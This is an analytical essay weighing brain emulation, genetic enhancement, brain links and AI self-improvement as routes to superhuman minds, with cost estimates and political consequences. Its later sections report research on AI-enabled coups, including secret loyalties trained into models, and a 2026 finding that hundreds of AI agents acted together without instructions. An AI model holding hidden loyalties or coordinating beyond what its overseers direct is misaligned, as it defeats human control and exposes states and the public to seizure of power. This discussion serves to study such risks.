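Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work. They have recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, but sampled each neuron only about once a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. They are also tracing the wiring of the same fish, which should help show how much of a brain's activity can be predicted from its structure.

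In mice, brain simulations now cover far more neurons than detailed wiring maps do. A team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses of mouse cortex, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. The largest detailed map covers only about 120,000 neurons, so the team had to fill in most of the wiring from general data about mice. The result is a plausible mouse cortex rather than a copy of any particular mouse's.

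### Scanning a human brain

Estimates of the cost of mapping a brain are falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, suggests it could take about five years and $100 million. Laboratories can now expand brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which makes the details visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also give each neuron its own colour, and AI can do much of the proofreading. Both estimates are forecasts, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain by either method.

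A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. A memo on emulation and AI, posted online in 2026 and written with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, estimates that scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscopes a year and cost about $4 billion. It assumes that engineers can combine the best existing way of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes, which nobody has done at the necessary resolution. The memo estimates that a scan with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. It bases that figure on a mouse scan that it describes as if it had happened, but the scan seems to be a version of the Wellcome Trust's forecast.

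Four billion dollars is well within the budget of a large technology company, so money may not be the main obstacle. Researchers can't record most of the neurons in a living human brain, so they will have to infer what each one does from its shape, connections and molecules. They also need to know the rules by which the brain learns, but nobody can follow the same synapses closely for days because the sharpest microscopes work only on dead tissue.

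In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for complete fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a human one. Schons has suggested that a human emulation could cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s if emulations of small brains succeed first, but allows that it could take another 20 to 50 years. Very advanced AI might shorten the wait, but the memo's author doubts that it could cut the remaining work to much less than a year, because cultured neurons take one to three months to mature and each test on a mouse takes weeks.

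A "digital twin" of the brain could be built sooner than a brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. If the model only learns to predict those data, Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation rather than an emulation.

### Twenty thousand chips for one mind

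The memo also estimates what a finished emulation would cost to run. The calculation depends mainly on memory:

1. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Storing the state of each one, with room for learning, takes about 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes.
2. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to 3.5 petabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses might reduce it to about 2.
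3. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes. Two petabytes would fill 25,000 of them, which the memo rounds down to 20,000.
4. Each chip costs about $2 an hour to rent, so the emulation costs about $40,000 an hour.

Arithmetic is a smaller problem than memory. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, and the computer can skip a synapse until a signal reaches it, so about 5,000 chips could do all the calculations. But the computer still has to keep every synapse in memory, because a signal could reach any of them at any time.

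The memo's starting figures for a human brain match the survey's. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes, and the memo starts with 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> and 2.7 petabytes before adding long-term learning. This is weak confirmation, because the memo took its figures from the survey's data. By the author's account, Claude mostly wrote the appendix containing the memo's calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues also used language models for parts of their first draft.

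Some of the inputs are uncertain. The web version of the survey leaves the number of human synapses undetermined, and since synapses take up nearly all the memory, any error in the memo's 170 trillion would change the price almost in proportion. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works without its weakest synapses. If it doesn't, the emulation needs about 40,000 chips and costs $80,000 an hour. But Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. About 7,000 of those would hold two petabytes, though each would cost more to rent. Estimates like these can also change a lot between drafts. The survey's figure for a mouse brain rose from about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in the original to between 50 and 100 times that in the web version. The $40,000 estimate is best read as a range from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand.

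### Five times human speed

Comparing the speeds of neurons and chips overstates how fast the memo's emulation would run, because each chip has to work through 4.3 million neurons in turn. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip switches billions of times a second, so a brain made of chips should be millions of times faster if every neuron had its own circuit. Speedups of that size have been common in writing about digital minds, including Vinge's story of a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers, and they usually come from this comparison.

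The emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time, so to run at human speed, the chips must finish each step and exchange signals within 100 microseconds. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds, and simulating the neurons alone takes about 11. At ten times they have 10, which isn't enough. More chips would raise this limit by sharing the work, but they would also raise the price. At a hundred times human speed, the chips have one microsecond per step, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. In the earlier race against the linked scientists, the company with a mind a hundred times faster than a human's would therefore have needed an AI or a very different kind of computer.

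An emulation running at a million times human speed would have a tenth of a nanosecond for each step, in which light travels three centimetres. Physics doesn't quite rule this out, because signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so distant parts of the computer wouldn't have to exchange signals at every step. But a machine that fast would have to be small and purpose-built, with something like a circuit for every neuron, and nobody knows how to make one. Even the factor of five is optimistic compared with existing simulations. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 chips ran 120 times slower than a brain.

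An emulated scientist running at five times human speed could do five years of thinking in one. Over a decade, that would be a great advantage over an equally good scientist with an ordinary brain, though the difference in speed would be too small for other people to seem motionless to the emulation.

### What cheaper emulation would need

Hanson's argument about the copied lawyer works only if her copies earn more than they cost to run. At $40,000 an hour, a copy running at human speed costs $80 million for a 2,000-hour work year. A copy running at five times human speed does the same work in 400 hours, for $16 million. If lawyers earn $100,000 a year, computing has to become 160 to 800 times cheaper before a copy can pay for its hardware. Assuming the price of computing halves every two years, that would take 15 to 20 years.

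Better hardware could shorten the wait for human brain emulations. *FPGAFly* (2026) reports running the wiring diagram of a fly's whole nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, on a single reprogrammable chip. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, and each has many more synapses.

The larger savings would have to come from leaving detail out of the emulation. In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second might be enough to do what a human brain does. About 15 H100 chips can perform that many, for around $30 an hour. But those chips have only 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, so the emulation would have to shrink to less than a thousandth of its size to fit. One way to try this is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation and then run only the smaller one.

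Distillation might work well for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, because the full emulation can quickly produce plenty of examples. It is much less likely to capture how a person's opinions and loyalties change over ten years, since the engineers might have to run the full emulation for ten years of its own time to find out. The distilled model might also be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, like the model trained on a diary. So reducing the computation an emulation needs in this way also weakens the grounds for trusting it as one would trust the original person.

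### What AI systems can already do

AI progress doesn't depend on any of this. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and roughly three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR can't say how much longer, because its present tasks don't give reliable results beyond that point.

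The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), used a stricter version of the measure, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. This length was doubling about every 4.2 months, or growing roughly sevenfold a year.

A task that takes two working days is long for an AI program, though short by an employee's standards. AI systems' abilities are also uneven in ways that a person's rarely are. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best system in July 2025 scored about 5 per cent on an earlier version. Yet people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a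 milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). An emulated mathematician would probably score lower on FrontierMath but be much better at noticing when a week's work had gone wrong.

Running several copies of a model can make up for some of its unreliability. If a model succeeds half the time and five copies try the same task independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. The real chance is usually lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked. Running a program will often show whether it works, but a bad business plan may look fine for a year.

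A shortage of copies doesn't seem to limit the power of present AI systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had tens of thousands of agents running at once. METR found in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had acted together without anyone instructing them to.

### The same chips, used two ways

The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy takes 8 to 16 chips. AI's advantage in numbers could shrink as models grow. If each copy took 100 chips, which the memo's author thinks possible by 2030, the same hardware would run 200 copies.

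AI copies are also faster. The AI in the persuasion experiments wrote about 500 times as many words a second as the debaters did, counting the time the debaters spent thinking. Unlike a brain emulation, an AI doesn't have to update billions of neurons ten thousand times for each second of thought. Its calculations are mostly large, regular multiplications, which AI chips have special circuits for. A brain simulation can't make much use of those circuits. A 2,000-word memo from a leading model costs a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. The emulation's memo would cost about a million times as much, without accounting for any difference in quality.

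The quality of an emulation's work could still justify the expense. At five times human speed, an hour of an emulation's work costs $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. Some people's time is worth more than $8,000 an hour, and a company might pay that for another copy of a brilliant chip designer if no AI could do her job. This is the best commercial case for early emulations, but it depends on AI stalling below her level long enough for someone to finish the scan. That looks unlikely if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every few months and human emulation is decades away. A lasting worldwide halt to AI development would make it more likely.

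Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies fits AI much better than it fits emulations. By the memo's figures, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations and nothing else. Matching Anthropic with just 20,000 emulations would take the equivalent of 400 million H100s, ten times that supply.

A government that gave 1 per cent of the world's AI chips to emulations could run about 20 of them at five times human speed. Together they would do roughly as much thinking as a hundred people. The computing would cost about $7 billion a year, far more than employing a hundred gifted people with ordinary brains, and possibly far more than the linked scientists. The same chips could run at least 25,000 copies of an AI. Some people group AI and emulations together because anyone can copy software, and in principle both can be copied.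 But until emulations become thousands of times cheaper, their owner would have a small, very expensive team of experts, far smaller than the workforce an AI company could run.

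## Whether an advantage on each route feeds its own growth

A small team of emulated experts would matter much more if its members could design better emulations, which could then design better ones still. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a loop of this kind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it with definitions. A machine at least as intelligent as an average person is AI, one more intelligent than anyone alive is AI+, and one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse is AI++. The argument then runs:

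1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

He uses "soon" to mean within decades. He adds that a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention could stop the sequence at any step.

Step 2 depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Step 3 also requires the new minds to take over the work of improvement, and each rise in intelligence to bring a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent minds. Chalmers thinks a critic would do best to attack this "proportionality thesis". A 10 per cent rise in intelligence might lead to only a 5 per cent rise in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the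 one after. The total gain would then level off at about 21 per cent. More intelligent minds might also be no better at designing other minds.

### Which methods can be extended

Chalmers doubts that emulation is extendible, because once a copy of a brain is accurate, a more accurate copy is no cleverer. He allows that people could run emulations faster, put them in large groups or modify them. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he expected modification to become easier after the first human emulation, because programmers could then edit software instead of scanning brains.

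Emulation may be extendible, but at $40,000 an hour, testing the modifications would be too expensive for anyone to extend it easily. At five times human speed, watching one altered copy for a year of its own time would take about ten weeks and cost about $70 million. Testing a thousand altered copies, as Sotala suggested, would cost $70 billion.

Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible either, since getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer babies. Chalmers thinks genetic engineering might change that. Bostrom expected genetic enhancement to get easier as the methods improved, then harder as returns fell. Gene-edited geneticists could perhaps find variants that their teachers had missed, so the advantage would feed its own growth, but only after they had grown up and trained.

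Members of a linked group could start designing a better link as soon as their own worked, but the next link would need new electrodes, safety trials and more surgery, and their brains might take months or years to learn to use it. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of how weak such a loop can be. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Similarly, a link that speeds up conversation would help engineers build the next link only if conversation had been slowing them down.

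Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be "at best a first stage", because cells are slow and the brain's layout may limit what it can do. At some point people would have to replace the biological part or build something else.

### Six months against 25 years

A round is the time between one generation of minds and the next generation that those minds helped to design. If every round adds the same amount, then:

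$$\text{total gain} = \frac{\text{years available}}{\text{length of a round}} \times \text{gain per round}$$

AI companies release new models every few months, so six months is a reasonable guess for a round of software improvement. Edited people need at least 20 years to grow up, plus time for training. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* estimates that people take 16 years to reach their full reasoning ability and 20 more to learn enough to lead a hardware design team. A round of 25 years is therefore optimistic for the genetic route.

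Over 50 years, software gets 100 rounds and edited people get two. If each round adds 10 points on an ability scale, software gains 1,000 points and edited people gain 20. One round of editing might well add more than one new AI model does, but it would have to add 50 times as much to match software's total gain.

This changes if each round's gain depends on the last. Suppose the first round adds *g* points and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds, the total is:

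$$g\,\frac{1 - r^{n}}{1 - r}$$

When *r* is exactly 1, the total is just *n* times *g*, as before. With a first gain of 10 points, the results after 50 years are:

| Each gain compared with the last | Software (100 rounds) | Edited people (2 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 20 points | 15 points |
| The same | 1,000 points | 20 points |
| 10 per cent larger | about 1.4 million points | 21 points |

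The figure of 1.4 million shows how quickly short rounds pull ahead once gains grow. It isn't a forecast, because something would run out long before then. If each round instead gains half as much as the last, software has almost all of its 20 points within three years, while edited people have 15 by year 50 and 17.5 by year 75. Software's lead then shrinks, as long as both routes have the same ceiling and the people behind still have the freedom and resources to carry on. Diminishing returns would therefore support the claim that all routes lead to the same capability in the end, but they wouldn't remove software's early lead.

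Rounds can also get shorter. Chalmers describes an old argument in which machines double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the machines now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. In theory they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. Physics rules that out, but speeds could still rise a long way before reaching physical limits.

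Edited people can't shorten their rounds like this. A brilliant geneticist might plan a set of edits in a month instead of a year, but the child would take just as long to grow up. Part of an AI round is also spent waiting. Suppose a new model takes two months to design and four to train and test. Designers who think a hundred times faster would cut the round from six months to just over four, unless they also found a quicker way to train.

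### Adults who edit themselves

The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), accepts that editing embryos is too slow for an intelligence explosion. He expects germline gains to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he says is "not a BioSingularity". His case for an explosion rests on adults editing their own genes. They wouldn't have to wait for a new generation, so each round of editing might take a few years or less.

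Pearce expects these "biohackers" to start with single genes and move on to hundreds, using software that predicts what each change will do. They would also grow new neurons from stem cells and reshape the skull to fit a larger brain. Only a few would need to understand DNA in detail, because the others could use tools with simple controls, as most people use computers without writing programs. Each improvement would make them better at planning the next, and progress in AI would improve their tools.

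One of Pearce's examples shows why this might be slow. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests a person who made the same change could also add a pain-dulling variant of another gene. But that change could have effects of its own, and Pearce admits the number of things to consider grows quickly. He also says proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades, and he expects biohackers to go ahead without them.

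People who skipped the trials would save time but learn less from each attempt, because they couldn't easily tell whether an edit, a drug or chance had made the difference. Software that predicted how hundreds of changes would affect a living brain would solve this, but nobody has such software. Adult editing also has a lower ceiling, which Benson-Tilsen put at two or three standard deviations, unless people can regrow and enlarge their brains. And the loop works quickly only if AI does much of the design, in which case the AI would be improving faster than the people using it. Pearce's explosion therefore looks more like a by-product of the AI route than a rival to it.

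### A loop that runs through the whole economy

Vinding doubts that any of these loops can run away on its own. People have always used their newest tools to make the next ones, and some of those tools already do things that no person could. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gave the example of Intel in 2010. Intel used its chips to run the design software for its next chips, so each generation helped produce a better one, but the company's growth still slowed as it got bigger.

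Vinding thinks the supply of programmers is only one of many limits on progress. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, a shortage of chips or energy would soon hold them up. To remove those shortages, they would have to improve mines, factories and power stations, which is what everyone else in the economy is already trying to do. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He accepts that the economy's growth rate has jumped before, but recent trends make him sceptical that it will do so again.

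There is some evidence that extra effort alone doesn't always speed up progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis. *Superintelligence 6* compares this funding with several measures of progress in the technology, some of which form almost straight lines when plotted, and finds surprisingly little connection. This is only one case, and private firms may have mattered more than governments, but it is evidence against assuming that doubling the effort doubles the progress.

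Vinding's argument works better against an explosion than against a lasting lead. If the economy grew by 3 per cent a year and one company grew by 30, that company would gain power over the others even without an explosion. It would still depend on suppliers, which might slow it down, but it could use its profits to buy them or to outbid its rivals for chips. This loop works through money and is open to users of any route, including the rich parents of an edited child.

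### AI research in 2026

AI is the only route on which the new minds already help to make their successors. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is AL4 on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. AI at least collaborated (AL3 or above) on more than 90 per cent of the work. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

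The rise is striking, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 35 per cent faster. The actual speedup is probably larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest. Even so, Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). One reason is that people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code, which Anthropic called a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

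Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be to speed itself up. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no more researchers or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their loop has three links:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
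2. More capable models add to the company's research effort. Nobody has measured how much.
3. More research effort improves the algorithms. Both roughly tripled each year in the data Cunningham and colleagues use, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient.

The loop sustains itself if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of at least 1 per cent. This requires each point on the index to add about 15 per cent to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

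Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the best model's score actually raises engineers' productivity by 9 per cent at most. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the best model's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of just under 0.6 per cent, so the loop would die out without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the true speed-up is about 1.55 times, which would be only 3 per cent a point.

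But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If nearly all of even the 1.55-fold gain had come with the last three points, each of those would have added about 16 per cent, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, suggests a faster trend may already have begun, because Anthropic seemed to make half a year's usual progress in two months. A single jump is weak evidence of a trend, and this one may have come from more computing power rather than AI's help.

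Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says public tests can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, though it reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 per cent of the published results in one test to nearly all of them in fifteen months. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

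Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, and making it free cuts the total by half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI will very likely help more with some parts of training than with others.

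An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become far better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at running a business or judging what voters will accept. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, spreads only to abilities that rise with it. How much power over other people it brings depends on which abilities those are. A company whose AI excelled only at training AI couldn't yet use its lead for much else, although it might sell the results and use the money to buy what it lacked.

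### How one route could speed up another

A slow route could still lead to fast growth if the people it produced went on to build AI. Bostrom expected cleverer humans to bring machine intelligence sooner, the clearest example of the indirect reach he described. But a child whose parents chose her as an embryo in 2026 won't be doing research until about 2050. She could hasten the arrival of superhuman AI only if nobody had built it by then, perhaps because governments had stopped the work. If governments later let the work resume, a generation of very able researchers might advance AI quickly.

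Emulation research could help AI long before anyone finishes an emulation. Some critics argue that the research will produce partial emulations for years before it produces a whole one. A partial emulation might accurately model how one type of neuron changes as it learns, or how one area of the brain stores memories. AI companies could copy the idea into their own systems, even if the result didn't resemble a person. On this argument, a project that stops halfway has mainly helped its competitors. Secrecy could prevent this, but a project large enough to succeed would have trouble keeping its findings secret for so long.

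It is unclear how much partial emulations would help. A wiring map alone may reveal little about how a brain learns, and AI has advanced very quickly without one. The critics' argument is strongest if human brains learn in a way that AI companies need and haven't found, such as whatever lets a child learn a new word from one or two examples.

AI can also speed up the other routes. It already helps proofread brain maps, and it could help geneticists identify variants that affect intelligence or help engineers decode signals from implants. This help would reach emulations and linked adults fairly soon, but edited people much later. Even if an AI identified every useful variant next year, the first children to carry them would not be ready to work on the next round of edits until the early 2050s.

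## Who commands the advantage and what everyone else keeps

If an AI company's models do most of the work of designing their successors, the company's managers decide how to use the results. A government that paid for a generation of edited children would have no such authority over them. They would be citizens with their own plans, and some would probably move abroad. An intelligence gap of the same size therefore gives power to different people depending on how it arises.

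### Who gives the orders

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. People who attempt a coup have always needed help from others, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the government running, and some coups have failed because those helpers refused. If AI systems could do the helpers' work, the plotters would no longer need their consent.

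Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could make a coup possible. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and the army and the civil service could then adopt the model without knowing of that loyalty. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

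Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and these scenarios assume that the AI does what its owner wants. In 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together without instructions, which suggests that owning a system doesn't always mean controlling it. An owner who can't rely on his AI is less likely to become a dictator, but that doesn't make everyone else safer.

No one can own an edited person, although a state could try to keep her loyal through schooling, pay and restrictions on travel. The Soviet Union tried most of these on its scientists. Andrei Sakharov helped design the country's hydrogen bomb and then became one of the government's best-known critics. It exiled him to a provincial city but couldn't make him want to work on weapons again. In a group of a thousand edited scientists, any of them could change their mind, and they would have to agree among themselves before they could act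 as a bloc.

Members of a linked group could also leave, at least if they can switch off their implants, though leaving might become harder over time. Someone who left after sharing memories with colleagues for ten years could lose access to knowledge she used every day. The company that made the implants might also control their software, which could give it more power over the group than any member had.

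An emulation could count as a person or as property. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that an accurate emulation would be conscious and that a human could survive as one. They also suggest that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. An emulated lawyer could then turn down a client, as her original could. But requiring consent might not protect emulations from exploitation, because an employer could find one unusually compliant person and copy only her.

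Legal rights would also be hard to enforce. As Bostrom and Shulman point out, someone could imprison, copy or kill a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside knowing. They think the authorities would need to inspect any hardware that could run such minds, and that stealing a copy could amount to kidnapping. Even with full legal rights, an emulation couldn't walk out of the building as a human employee can, because it would depend on whoever owned its 20,000 chips. Without those rights, its owner would have much the same command over it as an AI company has over its AI, though the emulation might bitterly resent it.

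### How long a lead lasts

A lead is worth less if rivals can soon copy it. If the leader improves at a steady rate and everyone else follows the same path after a fixed delay, then:

$$\text{margin} \approx \text{rate of improvement} \times \text{rivals' delay}$$

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show frontier models gaining about 15 points a year on its Capabilities Index, with followers about four months, or 5 points, behind. By Cunningham and colleagues' upper estimate, each point makes engineers 9 per cent more productive. Compounded over 5 points, that would make the leader's engineers at most 54 per cent more productive than the followers'. At 3 per cent a point, the advantage would be only about 16 per cent. Either advantage would help a company win customers, but neither looks large enough for world domination.

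The margin could grow quickly, though. If progress doubled to 30 points a year and the leader kept rivals a year behind, perhaps by keeping its best model for its own use, the margin would be 30 points instead of 5. A four-month lead is too short to buy up an economy, but it could be long enough for a coup, since the decisive part may take only a few days. Fast copying therefore protects rival companies from slow economic defeat better than it protects a state from a sudden attack.

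A country that adopts a germline method late misses the births that happen in the meantime. Suppose every parent in one country starts using a method this year, and a rival copies it after three years. About 65 years from now, everyone aged 20 to 64 in the first country will have been born under the programme, while three of the rival's 45 working-age year groups, or about 7 per cent, will have been born before its programme began. If the rival instead waits 20 years to see how the first children turn out, that number rises to 20 of the 45.

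The rival can't make up those births later, because germline methods do nothing for people already alive. An AI company that falls behind, by contrast, can replace every copy of its model as soon as it has a better one. But a country with selected babies can't do much with them for 20 years, so its rivals have plenty of time to respond and are in more danger from ignoring the programme than from being surprised by it.

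Emulations could spread faster than any of the others, since a thief would need only the file and somewhere to run it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that much of a state's wealth might one day consist of what its digital minds know, and that the state could lose it in a single act of piracy. The damage would be limited at first because few thieves could afford the hardware to run what they had stolen.

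A technology may also spread unevenly within a country for reasons besides price. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy where genetic enhancement is safe, voluntary and affordable. Many citizens distrust the government, scientists and large companies, so they refuse it, as many people refused mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Better-educated and more trusting families accept it. Over time their descendants become healthier and cleverer, co-operate more with one another and grow richer, while the families who refused fall behind.

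A free country could plausibly divide into two classes this way, but this assumes the enhancements are unquestionably beneficial. Parents who turned down embryo selection today would give up a few IQ points at most, and nobody knows all the side effects, so it would be unfair to accuse them of resisting the evidence. If a strong and safe method did arrive, a child couldn't reverse her parents' decision to refuse it, whereas someone who has avoided AI for ten years can start using it tomorrow.

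### Whether ordinary adults could lose their liberties

The philosopher Daniel Wikler has asked whether equal civil liberties depend on people having roughly equal abilities. He discussed the question in a chapter of the book *Human Enhancement*, which Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes at length. Wikler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies take some decisions away from people who can't manage their own affairs safely, in order to protect them.
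2. Whether someone can manage depends partly on the surroundings. A person with a mild intellectual disability may cope well on certain farms but not in a city.
3. The majority arranges those surroundings to suit itself, and nobody has a natural right to surroundings that suit the less able.
4. If enhanced people rearranged society to suit themselves, ordinary adults might no longer be able to manage in it.
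5. The enhanced would then be entitled to restrict ordinary adults' liberties for their own good.

Wikler accepts the conclusion, answering his own question with "In a word: yes". He also wonders whether we object only because we would be the ones under supervision. Hanson tests paternalists by asking whether those who believe their better judgement entitles them to run other people's lives would let people with greatly enhanced minds run theirs.

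One reply is that the law should set a minimum level of competence, which ordinary adults meet however clever anyone else becomes. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends the liberties of unenhanced people on classical liberal grounds, while accepting that competent people may sometimes restrict the liberties of those who are not competent. But step 2 is a problem for any fixed minimum, because someone who can handle today's bank accounts and contracts might be helpless with ones designed for people with an IQ of 150.

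The step from 4 to 5 is weaker. Most people can't understand all of their country's tax law, and we let them hire accountants instead of appointing guardians for them. Enhanced people could offer similar help, or keep a simpler version of each institution for anyone who wanted it. Guardianship would be justified only if such help failed, and even then only for the decisions people couldn't handle.

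Steps 1 to 4 could apply on any route. Embryo selection wouldn't make anyone incompetent, since a gain of 6 points is small compared with the differences among ordinary adults. AI could make people incompetent much sooner if companies let their systems negotiate contracts that no unaided person could follow. Ordinary people might manage with an AI of their own, but they would then rely on whoever supplied it.

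Step 5, as Wikler presents it, requires people who can claim the right to govern others because they are more intelligent. An AI company has no such claim, because owning a wise machine doesn't make its managers wiser than their customers. A government might still argue that people should have to follow the machine's advice, but that would need a separate argument, including some reason to trust the machine and the officials who chose it.

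Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, suggests that beings with far better ways of co-operating might be entitled to set up a political system in which we couldn't take part. Adults already deny children the vote and run governments that some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand. The comparison with children isn't very reassuring, since children get the vote when they grow up, while ordinary adults would remain excluded.

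Douglas doesn't think such harms obviously settle the case against enhancement. He cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who expects cleverer workers to benefit everyone through lower prices, faster science and better protection from disasters such as pandemics. Those gains are real, but they don't replace a vote, because someone could be healthier and richer than her grandparents and still have no influence on the laws she lives under.

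### A status above personhood

Enhanced people might also claim that they matter more than we do. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, uses "post-persons" for beings with higher moral status than persons. Moral status means how much a being counts in its own right, which affects what others may do to it. A post-person could have a stronger claim to protection without being morally better than anyone else.

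Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that there is a moral status higher than that of persons. As Agar explains, Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. On a view that goes back to Kant, a person is someone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable. People differ widely in how well they do this, but we don't rank them by it. Someone who did it far better would be an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else.

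Agar answers that there can be more than one threshold. A language school may put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced one. All existing people might be in the same moral class only because the differences between us are too small to matter.

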